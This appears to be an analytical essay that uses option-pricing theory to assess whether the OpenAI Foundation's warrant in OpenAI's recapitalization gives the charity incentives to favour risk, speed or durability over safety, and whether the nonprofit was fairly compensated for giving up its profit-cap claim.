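So far "risk" has meant only a wide spread of possible share prices, but people who worry about AI use the word to mean harm to other people. A safety measure can itself be a financial gamble, in which case a holder who likes gambles should welcome it.

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, comes closest to a scholarly treatment of this problem. He studies profit caps, which flatten an owner's payoff at the top, whereas a warrant makes it steeper. He imagines an AI company with two equal owners and an expected sale value of $100 million. Its managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the value to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million because of its cost. The feature adds $5 million on average, so an owner with no cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it.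 An owner whose proceeds are capped at $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, so that owner opposes it unless they care enough about the public to accept the loss.

Suppose someone holds a call option on Weiss's company with an exercise price of $110 million. The option is worthless if the company sells for $100 million, but with the safety feature it pays $10 million half the time. The option holder would back the feature more eagerly than either owner.

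The view therefore also depends on the premise that the strategies that could raise OpenAI's share price more than tenfold would mostly endanger the public. This is plausible, because a company worth $20 trillion would probably have built AI far more capable than today's and put it to work across much of the economy. Critics cited in the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* believe start-ups are already moving much too fast for research on aligning AI with human values to keep up. But the premise is about technology and markets, and it doesn't follow from option theory.

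The recapitalization's best-known critics raised other objections to the warrant. Mowshowitz objected to its secret terms and doubted that the company would ever honour it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, said the nonprofit's claim on profits above the old caps already entitled it to most of the company's cash flows, and called the stake and warrant a poor exchange for that claim. These critics wanted the nonprofit to receive more of the money from the very best outcomes. A larger warrant would have partly met their complaint, and it would also have strengthened the incentive to take risks.

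The nonprofit's old claim was also convex, since most of it would have paid out only after investors and employees had reached their caps. The columnist Matt Levine put the end of the caps at about $272 billion, in an estimate that Mowshowitz cites but considers low. If the estimate is roughly right, the company had already passed the caps at its $500 billion valuation. The recapitalization thus replaced one convex claim with another that was much further from paying out. This weakens the view as a complaint about the 2025 change, but not as an account of what the Foundation stands to gain now.

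### Damage that the company does not pay for

The cautious-or-bold example counts only money that reaches shareholders. Suppose the bold course also carries a 1% chance of an accident that causes 4,000 in damage to the public. The expected damage is then 40. If the company's starting value of 100 stands for $500 billion, the accident would cause $20 trillion in damage.

The Foundation bears very little of this cost. Suppose the accident happens after the bold course has already failed, when the company is worth 100. Even if a court took everything the company had, the public would still be left with a loss of 3,900. The average cost to all shareholders is 1, and the Foundation bears 0.26 of that through its 26 shares. The warrant adds nothing to the Foundation's loss, because it was already practically worthless at a share price of 1.

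Smaller harms do affect the share price to some extent. Ebrahim mentions several lawsuits against OpenAI over the safety of its products, many alleging wrongful death or psychological manipulation. Damages would reduce the company's value, so every shareholder has a reason to want the company to be careful. That reason doesn't extend to harm beyond what the company can pay, since limited liability, as Jensen and Meckling put it, "does not eliminate the basic risk, it merely shifts it". It also doesn't apply when nobody can prove who caused the harm.

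The plain stake also leaves out nearly all of the public's loss. The warrant adds a larger reward in the outcomes above the hurdle. If those outcomes come from the same gambles that could end in disaster, the public carries more of the risk without compensation.

The public is in a worse position than the lenders in Jensen and Meckling's theory, who can charge more, add conditions to the contract or refuse the loan. The public has no contract with OpenAI and can't charge it for the risk, so it has to rely on regulators, courts and whoever has the power to stop the company from the inside.

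### Why the Foundation is not an ordinary shareholder

An investment fund with the same warrant would also profit from risk, but few people would be alarmed, because everyone expects a fund to want high returns and it normally has to persuade a board that also answers to other shareholders. The Foundation chooses the whole board, and its safety committee can halt a release. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the Foundation protects the public as a loan contract protects lenders, but with more power, because it has a say in running the company.

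In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), recorded before the warrant existed, the economist Luigi Zingales argued that the nonprofit's control gets in the way of making money only if it stops investors from taking a course that is "very profitable but not very good for humankind". Otherwise, he argued, the nonprofit and the investors want the same thing. If he is right, the Foundation's powers are needed only when using them costs the most, and a warrant that pays only after enormous growth raises that cost further.

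A clear case is OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start assisting it, if that rival comes close to building AGI first. Keeping the promise would probably end any hope of a tenfold rise in the share price. The Foundation would also lose much of the future growth in the shares it already owns, so it would have reason to hesitate even without the warrant, but the warrant would give it more to lose.

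Other designs separate control from financial interest. Weiss describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to elect a growing share of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust's special shares carry only a very small claim on the company's money, so the trust gains almost nothing when Anthropic's share price rises. The trust may still be weak or badly informed, and Weiss doubts that such outsiders are always better judges of safety than the founders.

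OpenAI relies on rules instead. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the California agreement, the Safety and Security Committee may not consider shareholder returns, competitive pressure, financial implications or market timing. Such a rule limits the warrant's influence only when people agree that a decision is about safety and then follow the rule.

### Risky growth and rapid growth

Much of the concern about AI companies is about speed, and a warrant that rewards risk does not automatically reward speed. Take three paths for the share price, and assume a single test at year 15:

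- The price reaches 12 in year 4 and stays there.
- It stays low for most of the term, then reaches 12 in year 14.
- It reaches 30 in year 4 and has fallen back to 8 by year 15.

The warrant pays the same on the first two paths and nothing on the third, even though the third company grew fastest. Delaying a model by six months doesn't reduce the warrant's payout unless the delay still lowers the share price in 2040. If the test applied on every trading day, which OpenAI's wording makes less likely, the warrant would also pay on the third path.

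A company can also be risky without hurrying. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence, which says its business model insulates safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. An investor in such a company might wait a long time and then either make a fortune or lose everything. Conversely, OpenAI could grow quickly at low risk by selling its existing products in more countries, but that alone would probably not multiply the share price by ten.

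Speed does raise the warrant's value if early leads last. Suppose the first company to build AGI keeps most of the market for good, so that rushing raises the chance of a price of 40 from 7% to 10%. A warrant that brings 13 shares gains 15.6 on average, while the Foundation's ordinary shares gain about 30.4. The warrant here increases the pressure for speed by about half, but most of the pressure comes from the ordinary shares, and the company's other investors feel it too.

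Early leads may not last. On the same podcast as Zingales, the journalist Bethany McLean suggested that OpenAI once believed it was so far ahead that it could be generous, and that it no longer can. If a lead can vanish in a few years, rushing in 2027 does little for the share price in 2040. Leads in AGI might last longer than leads in chatbots, for instance if a very capable system speeds up the research that produces the next one. Someone who expects this will think the warrant rewards speed as well as risk.

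Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025) that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone, not to be first. He was not persuaded that OpenAI has to win the race to fulfil that mission. For those who think it does, the mission, the plain stake and perhaps the warrant are all reasons to move fast, so it would be hard to tell whether money had influenced a decision to hurry.

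### The reply that the Foundation is a charity

Jensen and Meckling's theory assumes an owner who wants to get rich. The Foundation has a legal duty to its mission and no owners to enrich, so the theory may not apply to it at all. On the podcast, Rose Chan Loui, who directs a UCLA centre on nonprofits, raised the danger that caution could cost OpenAI its valuation. Zingales, who cohosts the podcast, replied that the people in charge "shouldn't care about the money", because that is what it means to be a nonprofit. Chan Loui called this "the purest point of view".

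A director with no interest in personal wealth could still be tempted by a few hundred billion dollars because of the diseases it might cure. This charitable motive can make the gamble easier to defend, since the winnings go to good causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that OpenAI has said keeping equity and control lets the nonprofit's philanthropic capacity grow with the company's commercial success. Chan Loui described the temptation, saying that even if the mission called for shutting OpenAI down, doing so would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs.

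The reply has to show that the Foundation weighs money differently from an investor. The Foundation might do so by counting the public's losses in full. In the accident example, a warrant that brings 13 free shares makes the bold course worth 23.4 more to the Foundation than the cautious one, before subtracting dilution, but the bold course costs the public about 39 on average. A charity that cared as much about a dollar of damage as about a dollar of grants would therefore choose caution. That choice would depend, however, on its own estimate of the risk of a rare disaster, which is as easy to distort as its estimate of the chance of a fortyfold rise.

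The Foundation might also find that extra money does less and less good. This is the most effective form of the reply, because even a slight decline is enough to make caution the better choice. With 13 free shares and no dilution, the Foundation chooses between a certain 156 and a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,560 and a 90% chance of 26. The gamble averages 179.4, so it is better if each doubling of the money does twice as much good, but the certain 156 is better if each doubling does only 87% more good. Most large foundations would probably accept that their second hundred billion dollars would achieve less than their first. The warrant is most likely to pay in a world after AGI, where OpenAI has warned, in a line that Mowshowitz reproduces, that it may be difficult to know what role money will play.

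Nobody outside the Foundation knows whether its directors reason like this, and one piece of evidence suggests they don't. OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim found that the filing for 2024 had dropped "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and he took this as a sign that profit had become a higher priority. But a change of wording is weak evidence of how the directors will vote, and the current agreements put the mission ahead of profit on questions of safety.

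The safety committee's two known requests to delay a model are a weak test of whether the warrant influences the Foundation's decisions, since a short delay barely affects a share price measured in 2040. A better test would be a decision in which the safe choice meant giving up a serious chance of a tenfold rise in that price, such as stopping OpenAI's own work to help a rival, but the Foundation is not known to have faced one.

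## The view that the warrant ties the charity to long-run success

OpenAI presents the Foundation's financial interest in the company as a strength of the new structure. If the company does well for decades, the charity will have more to spend on its mission, and the warrant adds to that only if the success lasts. On this view, the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to want the company to succeed over the long run, and the public a larger share of the gains if AI proves enormously valuable.

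### OpenAI's case

The Foundation now holds the same kind of stock as other shareholders, which OpenAI describes as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". Taylor made the same point about philanthropy, saying that as the company succeeds, the nonprofit's stake is worth more and the nonprofit can give more away. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor Taylor considers that the Foundation might sometimes have to resist growth.

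OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, and its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, gave a longer defence in *A New Chapter for OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025), a discussion published in the week of the recapitalization. Achiam was most excited that the nonprofit can now start spending while the technology develops, instead of waiting years for serious money as it would have under the old structure. He called that structure "creakier than any of us had anticipated" and said everyone got "fair value for every part of this transition", but gave no figures.

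Kwon, a former lawyer for investors, said that investors will bet on a new technology but dislike unfamiliar legal structures. A familiar structure brings in more capital, which buys more computing power. He added that whoever releases the most advanced systems will shape how safety standards are set. If he is right, the company's growth serves the mission directly, even before the Foundation makes any grants.

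Achiam's point about timing is a much better argument for the plain stake than for the warrant, which probably pays nothing until 2040. Even the plain stake has funded little so far. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to EconoTimes. In March 2026 it pledged to give $1 billion over the next year, as reported in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That was about half a percent of the value of its shares at the time.

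### A public share of very large gains

A better argument for the warrant is that it raises the charity's share in exactly those outcomes where AI makes the company worth many trillions of dollars. Altman once said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have that value. Mowshowitz quotes the passage by the journalist Garrison Lovely in which this line appears.

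The outcomes in which the warrant pays out may also be those in which the public most needs the money. A company worth $20 trillion might have automated a large part of the economy, leaving many people without work. A warrant that pays out then would act a little like insurance. This partly answers the point that a very rich charity gets less good out of each extra dollar, because the problems could grow along with the charity's wealth.

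OpenAI has made similar arguments elsewhere. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would hold assets tied to the growth of AI companies. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman later suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. The warrant might increase the Foundation's stake by about the same amount. If it is an ordinary call covering new shares equal to 10% of those in existence, the Foundation would own about 31% of a $20 trillion company, compared with 26% without the warrant. But the Foundation's unelected directors choose its grants, and they don't answer to voters for that spending as a government does.

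### What the nonprofit was owed under the profit cap

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit was owed everything above the profit cap. OpenAI (2019) explained in the announcement *OpenAI LP* that the cap was a set of limits negotiated separately with each investor. For the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the limit after earning $1 billion.

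Adding up everyone's limits gives the total that had to go to investors and employees before the nonprofit received everything else. If C is that total and V is the value of the whole company, the nonprofit's claim was worth

max(V − C, 0)

at the end, which is the payoff of a call option on the company with an exercise price of C. This is a simplification. Investors would have reached their limits at different times, so the nonprofit's share would have risen in steps. The nonprofit also had a small ordinary stake, reported in 2023 as about 2%.

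OpenAI has never published C. On Levine's estimate of $272 billion, the company had already passed the exercise price by the time of the recapitalization. But the limits may not have been fixed. According to press reports from 2023 collected in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, they were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, $272 billion would grow to about $4.2 trillion in fifteen years, close to the $5 trillion at which the warrant starts to pay. The limits would also have risen faster than the 16.6% a year by which the share price must grow to clear the warrant's hurdle.

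Altman defended dropping the limits in a May 2025 letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. He argued that they made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many companies will build it. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, the nonprofit gave up little by losing its claim to the excess, but the warrant is also unlikely to pay. If a tenfold rise is a serious possibility, the warrant is valuable, but the claim it partly replaced was valuable too.

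### The old and new payoffs compared

The table shows what the nonprofit would have if OpenAI were sold in 2040. The new package is the 26% stake plus an ordinary call option on new shares equal to 10% of existing shares, a size the tax filing implies at 60% volatility. The figures include dilution from the warrant but assume the company issues no other shares.

| Value of the company | Old claim, limits fixed at $272 billion | Old claim, limits rising to $4.2 trillion | New package |
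|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.05 trillion |
| $0.5 trillion | $0.23 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2.73 trillion | $0 | $0.78 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $0.81 trillion | $1.30 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $5.81 trillion | $2.94 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19.73 trillion | $15.81 trillion | $6.21 trillion |

The new package is less convex than the old claim in the sense that the nonprofit's share of each extra dollar of company value changes much less. Under the old claim, that share rose from nothing below the limits to the whole dollar above them. Under the new package, it rises from 26 cents below $5 trillion to about 33 cents above.

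The new package can also make gambling more attractive than the old claim did, depending on the limits. The earlier example compared a certain $3 trillion with a bold course that leads to $20 trillion one time in ten and $500 billion otherwise. With limits fixed at $272 billion, all three outcomes are above the limits, so the nonprofit would have borne the whole $550 billion fall in the average and had a strong reason to choose caution. The new package favours caution by only about $42 billion. With the rising limits, the new package makes gambling less attractive, because the old claim pays nothing at $3 trillion but $1.6 trillion on average under the bold course.

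The old claim also encouraged gambling if the company got into trouble. Suppose the company could choose between a safe course that would make it worth $250 billion and a gamble with equal chances of making it worth $500 billion or nothing. With the limits fixed at $272 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing from the safe course and an average of $114 billion from the gamble. The new package is worth $65 billion on average either way.

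The option formula gives a broader comparison. These are estimated values at the recapitalization, with the same inputs as before and leaving out dilution.

| Volatility | Old claim, fixed limits | Old claim, rising limits | New package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $401 billion | $125 billion | $141 billion |
| 60% | $441 billion | $273 billion | $156 billion |
| 80% | $470 billion | $384 billion | $168 billion |

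Doubling volatility from 40% to 80% adds $27 billion to the new package, compared with $69 billion to the old claim with fixed limits and about $259 billion to the old claim with rising ones. The nonprofit therefore has less to gain from volatility in dollars than it used to. In percentage terms, the new package gains 19%, slightly more than the 17% for the old claim with fixed limits, while the old claim with rising limits triples in value. The recapitalization clearly reduced the reward for risk only if the limits were rising, or were much higher than Levine thought.

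All this assumes that the warrant is an ordinary call option. If it instead grants free shares equal to 7% of those in existence, the Foundation's wealth would jump by about $240 billion when the company's value passes $5 trillion. The old claim had no such jump. With it, a company valued at $4.9 trillion near the test date would have an unusually strong reason to gamble.

### Whether the charity received too little

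The deal's best-known critics, the coalition Not For Private Gain, thought the nonprofit had been underpaid. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) noted that the nonprofit had given up its right to all profits above the limits in exchange for 26% of the company and a "warrant of unspecified value". The coalition would have been pleased if this package matched the expected value of the old claim under the projections OpenAI showed investors, but thought that unlikely. It also said nobody could fully judge the exchange until OpenAI disclosed the limits and the warrant's terms.

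Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. With fixed limits, the table above gives a shortfall of $260 billion to $302 billion, close to his lower figure. His higher figure is more than investors thought the whole company was worth, so it makes sense only if they were badly undervaluing OpenAI.

The shortfall depends heavily on the limits. If they were rising by 20% a year, the nonprofit came out about $16 billion ahead at 40% volatility and $117 billion behind at 60%. The shortfall also depends on timing, because under the formula investors wait until 2040 for their money, which raises the estimated value of the old claim. If OpenAI had paid them $272 billion at once, the nonprofit would have been left with $228 billion, about $72 billion more than the new package at 60% volatility. Achiam could therefore be right about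 fair value, but only if the limits were high or rising.

Microsoft's stake made Mowshowitz more suspicious. Microsoft said it had held 32.5% of the for-profit, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. If that figure also excluded the nonprofit's interest, giving the nonprofit 26% should have cut Microsoft's stake to about 24%, yet Microsoft received 27%. He guessed that Microsoft had insisted on a larger share than the nonprofit. But he had no inside information, and the 32.5% may already have accounted for the nonprofit's interest, in which case new investment alone could explain the fall to 27%.

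One reader of Mowshowitz's post replied that if OpenAI couldn't become a normal company, it would have been worth less than the 26% stake anyway. OpenAI was under some pressure to convert. Lovely reported in his newsletter Obsolete that investors could take back $20 billion of a recent $40 billion round if it didn't do so by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz doubted they would, because investors who had bought in at much lower valuations were unlikely to want a refund. He also argued that OpenAI could have offered new investors uncapped shares without lifting the caps on earlier investments.

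The reader's reply can still be right if the conversion made the company much more valuable. Suppose OpenAI would have reached $1 trillion under the old structure. If the limits had stayed fixed, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion, and its 26% stake would match that only if the conversion raised the company's value to $2.8 trillion. If the limits had risen above $1 trillion by then, the nonprofit would have received nothing, so its stake would leave it better off as long as the company survived.

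### More money and a stronger incentive

Not For Private Gain raised concerns about both underpayment and incentives in the same part of its statement, although the two are in tension. It first objected that the public might lose money. It then warned that the tenfold trigger gives the nonprofit an incentive to favour speed when caution might serve the public better, and that this might bias the safety committee's decisions about releasing models. The warning is brief and doesn't use option theory.

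These critics would probably reply that control and the profit cap mattered more to them than the amount of money. The coalition ranked the Foundation's approval rights over safety as the most important improvement on OpenAI's first plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no special control. Mowshowitz thought the new powers would matter more than the profits if those powers lasted and the Foundation used them wisely. But he feared that giving up money tends to lead to giving up control.

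Others had rejected the idea of a fair price. While OpenAI was still pursuing the first plan, a former employee asked Lovely to imagine a nonprofit that existed to make nuclear technology benefit humanity and held a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked at what price it should sell that interest. The UCLA law scholar Michael Dorff thought no amount of money would help OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better than control did. His colleague Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless". A more generous warrant would therefore not have satisfied them, though their objection applies less to the final deal, which kept some of that control.

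The cap also limited what everyone else could gain. An investor who had reached the limit would have gained nothing more if the company grew from $5 trillion to $20 trillion, and so had no financial reason to push for that growth. Now every shareholder would gain from it. A capped owner can have bad incentives too, as Weiss's safety feature showed, but removing the cap gave the other shareholders more reason to press the Foundation for rapid growth, however the warrant affects the Foundation's own incentives.

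OpenAI could also have paid the nonprofit more without rewarding risk. If the warrant was worth $26.8 billion, existing shareholders could instead have given up ordinary shares of the same value, raising the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 31%. The Foundation's holdings would have had the same value on paper, and that value would have risen and fallen in proportion to the share price. The warrant kept the other shareholders' percentages higher unless the company grew tenfold, which may be why they accepted it.

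### Does the warrant reward durability?

A warrant that pays only after 15 years is worthless if the company collapses in year 14. Suppose OpenAI has a 4% chance each year of going bankrupt or being permanently shut down. Its chance of lasting 15 years is then about 54%. If better management halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 74%, and the warrant becomes more than a third more valuable if nothing else changes.

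The Foundation's ordinary shares would also lose their value if the company collapsed, but the Foundation can presumably sell them over time and spend the proceeds. A bankruptcy in 2038, for example, wouldn't affect money it had already spent on medical research. If the Foundation can't sell the warrant, it keeps some financial interest in the company's survival no matter how many ordinary shares it sells. This is the best reason to think the warrant adds to the long-term incentive the Foundation already had.

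The argument weakens once safety costs growth. In this example, the share price starts at 1, the hurdle is 10, and the company either fails completely or grows at a steady rate:

| | Faster course | More durable course |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure | 4% | 2% |
| Yearly growth while it survives | 20% | 18% |
| Chance of lasting fifteen years | 54% | 74% |
| Final share price if it survives | 15.4 | 12.0 |
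| Average value of an ordinary share | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Average payoff of an ordinary call | 2.9 | 1.5 |

An ordinary shareholder prefers the durable course, but the call is worth twice as much under the faster one. The call pays only on the part of the price above 10, so the higher final price more than makes up for the greater chance of failure. If the Foundation holds 26 of the company's 100 shares and a call on 10 more, its whole holding is worth about 240 on average under the durable course and 237 under the faster one, after dilution. The warrant therefore removes almost all of the financial reason the Foundation would have to prefer the durable course if it held only shares.

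A warrant for free shares would instead favour the durable course, as ordinary shares do. Both courses clear the hurdle if the company survives, so a promised free share is worth as much as an ordinary one. But if the durable course grew by only 16% a year, the final price would be about 9.3 and the warrant would pay nothing in either form, so durability helps the warrant holder only when the company also grows fast enough to clear the hurdle.

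### Harms that the company survives

At most, a long horizon discourages recklessness that would reduce the company's value in 2040. A warrant can make the Foundation more sensitive to such losses than ordinary shares would. If a scandal takes 3% off a final share price of 15, an ordinary share loses 3% of its value, but a warrant with an exercise price of 10 loses 9%. If the final price would have been 8 without the scandal, the holder loses nothing because the warrant would have been worthless anyway.

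The warrant tracks only OpenAI's financial success, and the company would survive many serious harms caused by AI. An AI system might put people out of work, damage children's mental health or help someone carry out a cyberattack on another firm without costing OpenAI much. The Foundation's $1 billion pledge includes money to reduce AI's effects on jobs and mental health, so it evidently expects some of these problems to arise while the company prospers. The accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf told the Associated Press, in the story carried by WTOP News, that whether the product serves humanity matters as much as whether the wealth goes to charity.

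Government action might not reduce the warrant's value much either. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with a US export control directive, and by the end of the month it said it had clearance to restore them, according to Avcioglu. An interruption of a few weeks, like a short delay to a model, would have little effect on the warrant's value. Only an order that permanently closed OpenAI or held back its growth for years would threaten that value. Harms that appear after 2040 would affect it only if investors anticipated them.

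The durability argument also implies a conflict of interest when the company itself is the danger. If the Foundation closed OpenAI to prevent a disaster, the warrant would be as worthless as if the company had gone bankrupt. The charter promise to help a safer rival raises the same conflict. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even though its investors might get nothing, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety.

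## The view that the warrant is too small to matter

Even without the warrant, the Foundation would own about a quarter of OpenAI Group and would lose billions of dollars whenever one of its decisions lowered the share price. On this view, the warrant adds only a little to this financial incentive, so people who worry about the Foundation's incentives should worry about its existing shares instead. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would ever honour the warrant, which is a different reason to discount it. If the Foundation doesn't expect to collect on the warrant, the warrant gives it little reason to take risks.

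The Foundation's existing shares would provide most of its money from OpenAI even if the company succeeded beyond almost anyone's forecast. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Lovely, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about AGI, that puts OpenAI's value at $30.9 trillion. Mowshowitz calls the calculation silly, but it is useful as an extreme case. At that value, a 26% stake would be worth about $8.0 trillion. An ordinary call on 10 new shares for every 100 existing ones would raise the total to about $9.8 trillion, if the company issued no other shares.

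Comparing totals doesn't settle the question, though, because an incentive depends on how much a holding's value changes when the company does something different.

### Sensitivity to price and to volatility

Sensitivity to price is the change in a holding's value when the share price rises by 1%. Sensitivity to volatility is the change in its value when volatility rises by ten percentage points and today's share price stays the same. Traders call the underlying rates of change delta and vega, respectively.

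The tax filing valued the Foundation's stake, excluding the warrant, at $140.2 billion, so a 1% rise in the share price adds $1.4 billion. Higher volatility doesn't change the stake's value if the share price stays the same.

If the warrant grants free shares, each promised share is worth S × Φ(d1) under the pricing formula. A small rise in the share price increases that value at the rate

Φ(d1) + φ(d1) / (σ√T)

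per dollar, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The first term appears because the promised share is worth more whenever the warrant pays. The second appears because the price is now closer to the hurdle, which makes payment more likely.

At 60% volatility, with the starting price at $1, d1 is 0.461, Φ(d1) is 0.678, φ(d1) is 0.359 and σ√T is 2.324. The rate is 0.678 + 0.359/2.324 = 0.832. Dividing by the promised share's value of 0.678 gives 1.23, so a 1% rise in the share price raises the warrant's value by 1.23%, or about $0.33 billion on a warrant worth $26.8 billion.

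As volatility rises, d1 changes at the rate −d2/σ, so the value of a promised share changes at the rate

−S × φ(d1) × d2 / σ

Whether higher volatility raises or lowers the value of a right to free shares depends on the sign of d2. When the model's probability of payment is below one half, d2 is negative and higher volatility raises the value.

With d2 at −1.862, the value of each promised share rises with volatility at a rate of 0.359 × 1.862 / 0.6 = 1.11, so ten more points of volatility add about 11 cents. That is 16% of the share's 68-cent value, or $4.4 billion across the whole warrant. The rate falls as volatility rises, so repricing the warrant at 70% volatility gives a more accurate gain of $3.8 billion.

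The warrant increases the Foundation's sensitivity to the share price by less than a quarter, but it accounts for all of the Foundation's sensitivity to volatility, because the shares the Foundation already holds have none.

### How much value the Foundation would trade for risk

Suppose the company can choose a strategy that raises its volatility from 60% to 70% but lowers its share price. The warrant gains $3.8 billion from the extra volatility. Each 1% fall in the share price costs the Foundation about $1.4 billion on its plain stake and $0.35 billion on the warrant, which is slightly more sensitive to price now that it is worth more. The gain and loss cancel when the share price falls by about 2.2%, or by 2.5% using the $4.4 billion estimate of the warrant's gain.

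This is a modest appetite for risk. Ten extra points of volatility for fifteen years would change OpenAI greatly, and in the model would lower the median final share price from 13 cents to 5 cents. The Foundation would accept this change only if it reduced the company's $539 billion value by less than about $12 billion. Someone who held only the warrant would accept a fall of up to 11% in the share price. Dilution from the warrant's own shares further reduces the largest fall the Foundation would accept, to about 1.7%.

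The same calculation applies to precautions. If a safety measure lowered volatility from 70% to 60%, it would have to raise the share price by a little over 2% to leave the Foundation no worse off. It might easily do so by helping the company avoid lawsuits or a ban on an important product.

The extra volatility also spreads out the possible values of the plain stake, which matters if each additional dollar does less good than the last. If each doubling of the Foundation's money did 96% more good rather than 100%, the wider spread would cancel the warrant's gain. Reversing the earlier choice between a cautious and a bold course would take a much steeper decline in the good done by each additional dollar.

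Although $3.8 billion is only 2.3% of the Foundation's reported assets, it is a lot of money for a charity that gave away about $41 million in 2025, so the Foundation might still notice it.

### Lower volatility and an ordinary call

The result depends on the volatility the appraiser assumed and on the form of the warrant. The table shows how much the warrant gains from a ten-point rise in volatility, and how far the share price would have to fall to cancel that gain. Every row starts from a warrant value of $26.8 billion.

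| Starting volatility | Gain, free shares | Break-even fall in price | Gain, ordinary call | Break-even fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $10.9 billion | 5.7% | $18.8 billion | 9.1% |
| 60% | $3.8 billion | 2.2% | $6.6 billion | 3.7% |
| 80% | $1.6 billion | 1.0% | $2.8 billion | 1.7% |

The incentive to take risk is larger at 40% partly because the warrant must then cover more shares to be worth $26.8 billion. Each of those shares also gains more from added risk, because a steadier company is less likely to exceed the hurdle by a wide margin.

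The view is weaker if the warrant is an ordinary call, which fits OpenAI's wording better. In the ordinary-call columns, the Foundation would break even if the share price fell 9% and volatility rose ten points, which gives it a noticeable incentive to favor risk. But if the $26.8 billion is the market value of the shares that the warrant covers, the warrant is much smaller, and the break-even fall is below 3% at all three volatilities, whichever form the warrant takes.

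These figures also use the share price and remaining term at the recapitalization. By November 2026 the price had roughly doubled, which made the plain stake much more valuable and brought the hurdle closer. For free shares at 60% volatility, the break-even fall had shrunk from 2.2% to about 1.6%.

These percentages are small, but the warrant had a larger effect in the earlier choice between a certain price of 6 and a one-in-ten chance of 40. There, a warrant yielding about 7.2 shares was enough to make the Foundation accept an average price 18% lower. The warrant is worthless at a certain price of 6, so all of its value came from taking the risk. A company with 60% volatility is already risky, and adding more risk raises the warrant's value much less. The warrant would therefore matter more if OpenAI settled into a steady business heading for a price somewhat below the hurdle.

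### One year before the test

This can change by October 2039, when the warrant has a year left. Suppose OpenAI has matured and its volatility is 40%. The starting price was $1 and the hurdle is $10. The table shows what each promised share would be worth at three share prices, both at that volatility and if it rose to 50% for the final year.

| Share price | Free share at 40% | Free share at 50% | Ordinary call at 40% | Ordinary call at 50% |
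|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.39 | $0.74 | $0.06 | $0.16 |
| $9 | $4.68 | $4.96 | $1.21 | $1.57 |
| $12 | $9.35 | $9.11 | $3.19 | $3.56 |

At a share price of $5, larger swings almost double the free share's value because they give the price a better chance of reaching the $10 hurdle. At $9 the gain is only 6%. At $12 the free share loses value because the price is already above the hurdle and larger swings could take it back below, so the Foundation would have a reason to prefer smaller swings.

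The switch from gaining to losing happens slightly above the hurdle, at the price where d2 is zero. With a year left, that price is about $10.40 at 40% volatility and $11.40 at 60%. It moves towards $10 as the test approaches.

An ordinary call gains from more volatility at all three prices. If the price falls from $12 to $9, the call's holder loses only $2, the amount by which the price had exceeded the hurdle, while the holder of a right to a free share loses the full $12. So only a warrant that grants free shares would make the Foundation cautious when the price is above the hurdle.

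Ordinary share-price volatility in the final year would still matter little to the Foundation compared with the value of the shares it already owns. If the warrant gave it 7 free shares per 100 existing ones, the Foundation would accept an extra ten points of volatility only if they lowered the share price by less than about 1.6% at $5, or 0.6% at $9. At $12, it would accept a share price about 0.4% lower to avoid them.

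### A last gamble

Suppose instead that on the final day before the test, the company can make a bet that is equally likely to raise or lower its share price by $3. The bet doesn't change the average price, so the plain stake gains nothing on average.

| Price before the bet | Free share without the bet | Free share with the bet | Ordinary call without the bet | Ordinary call with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
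| $5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $9 | $0 | $6 | $0 | $1 |
| $12 | $12 | $7.50 | $2 | $2.50 |

The bet is worth most to the warrant holder when the share price is just below the hurdle. At $9, a win gives the holder a free share worth $12, and a loss costs the holder nothing. At $5, the price would still be below the hurdle after a win, so only a much bigger gamble would help.

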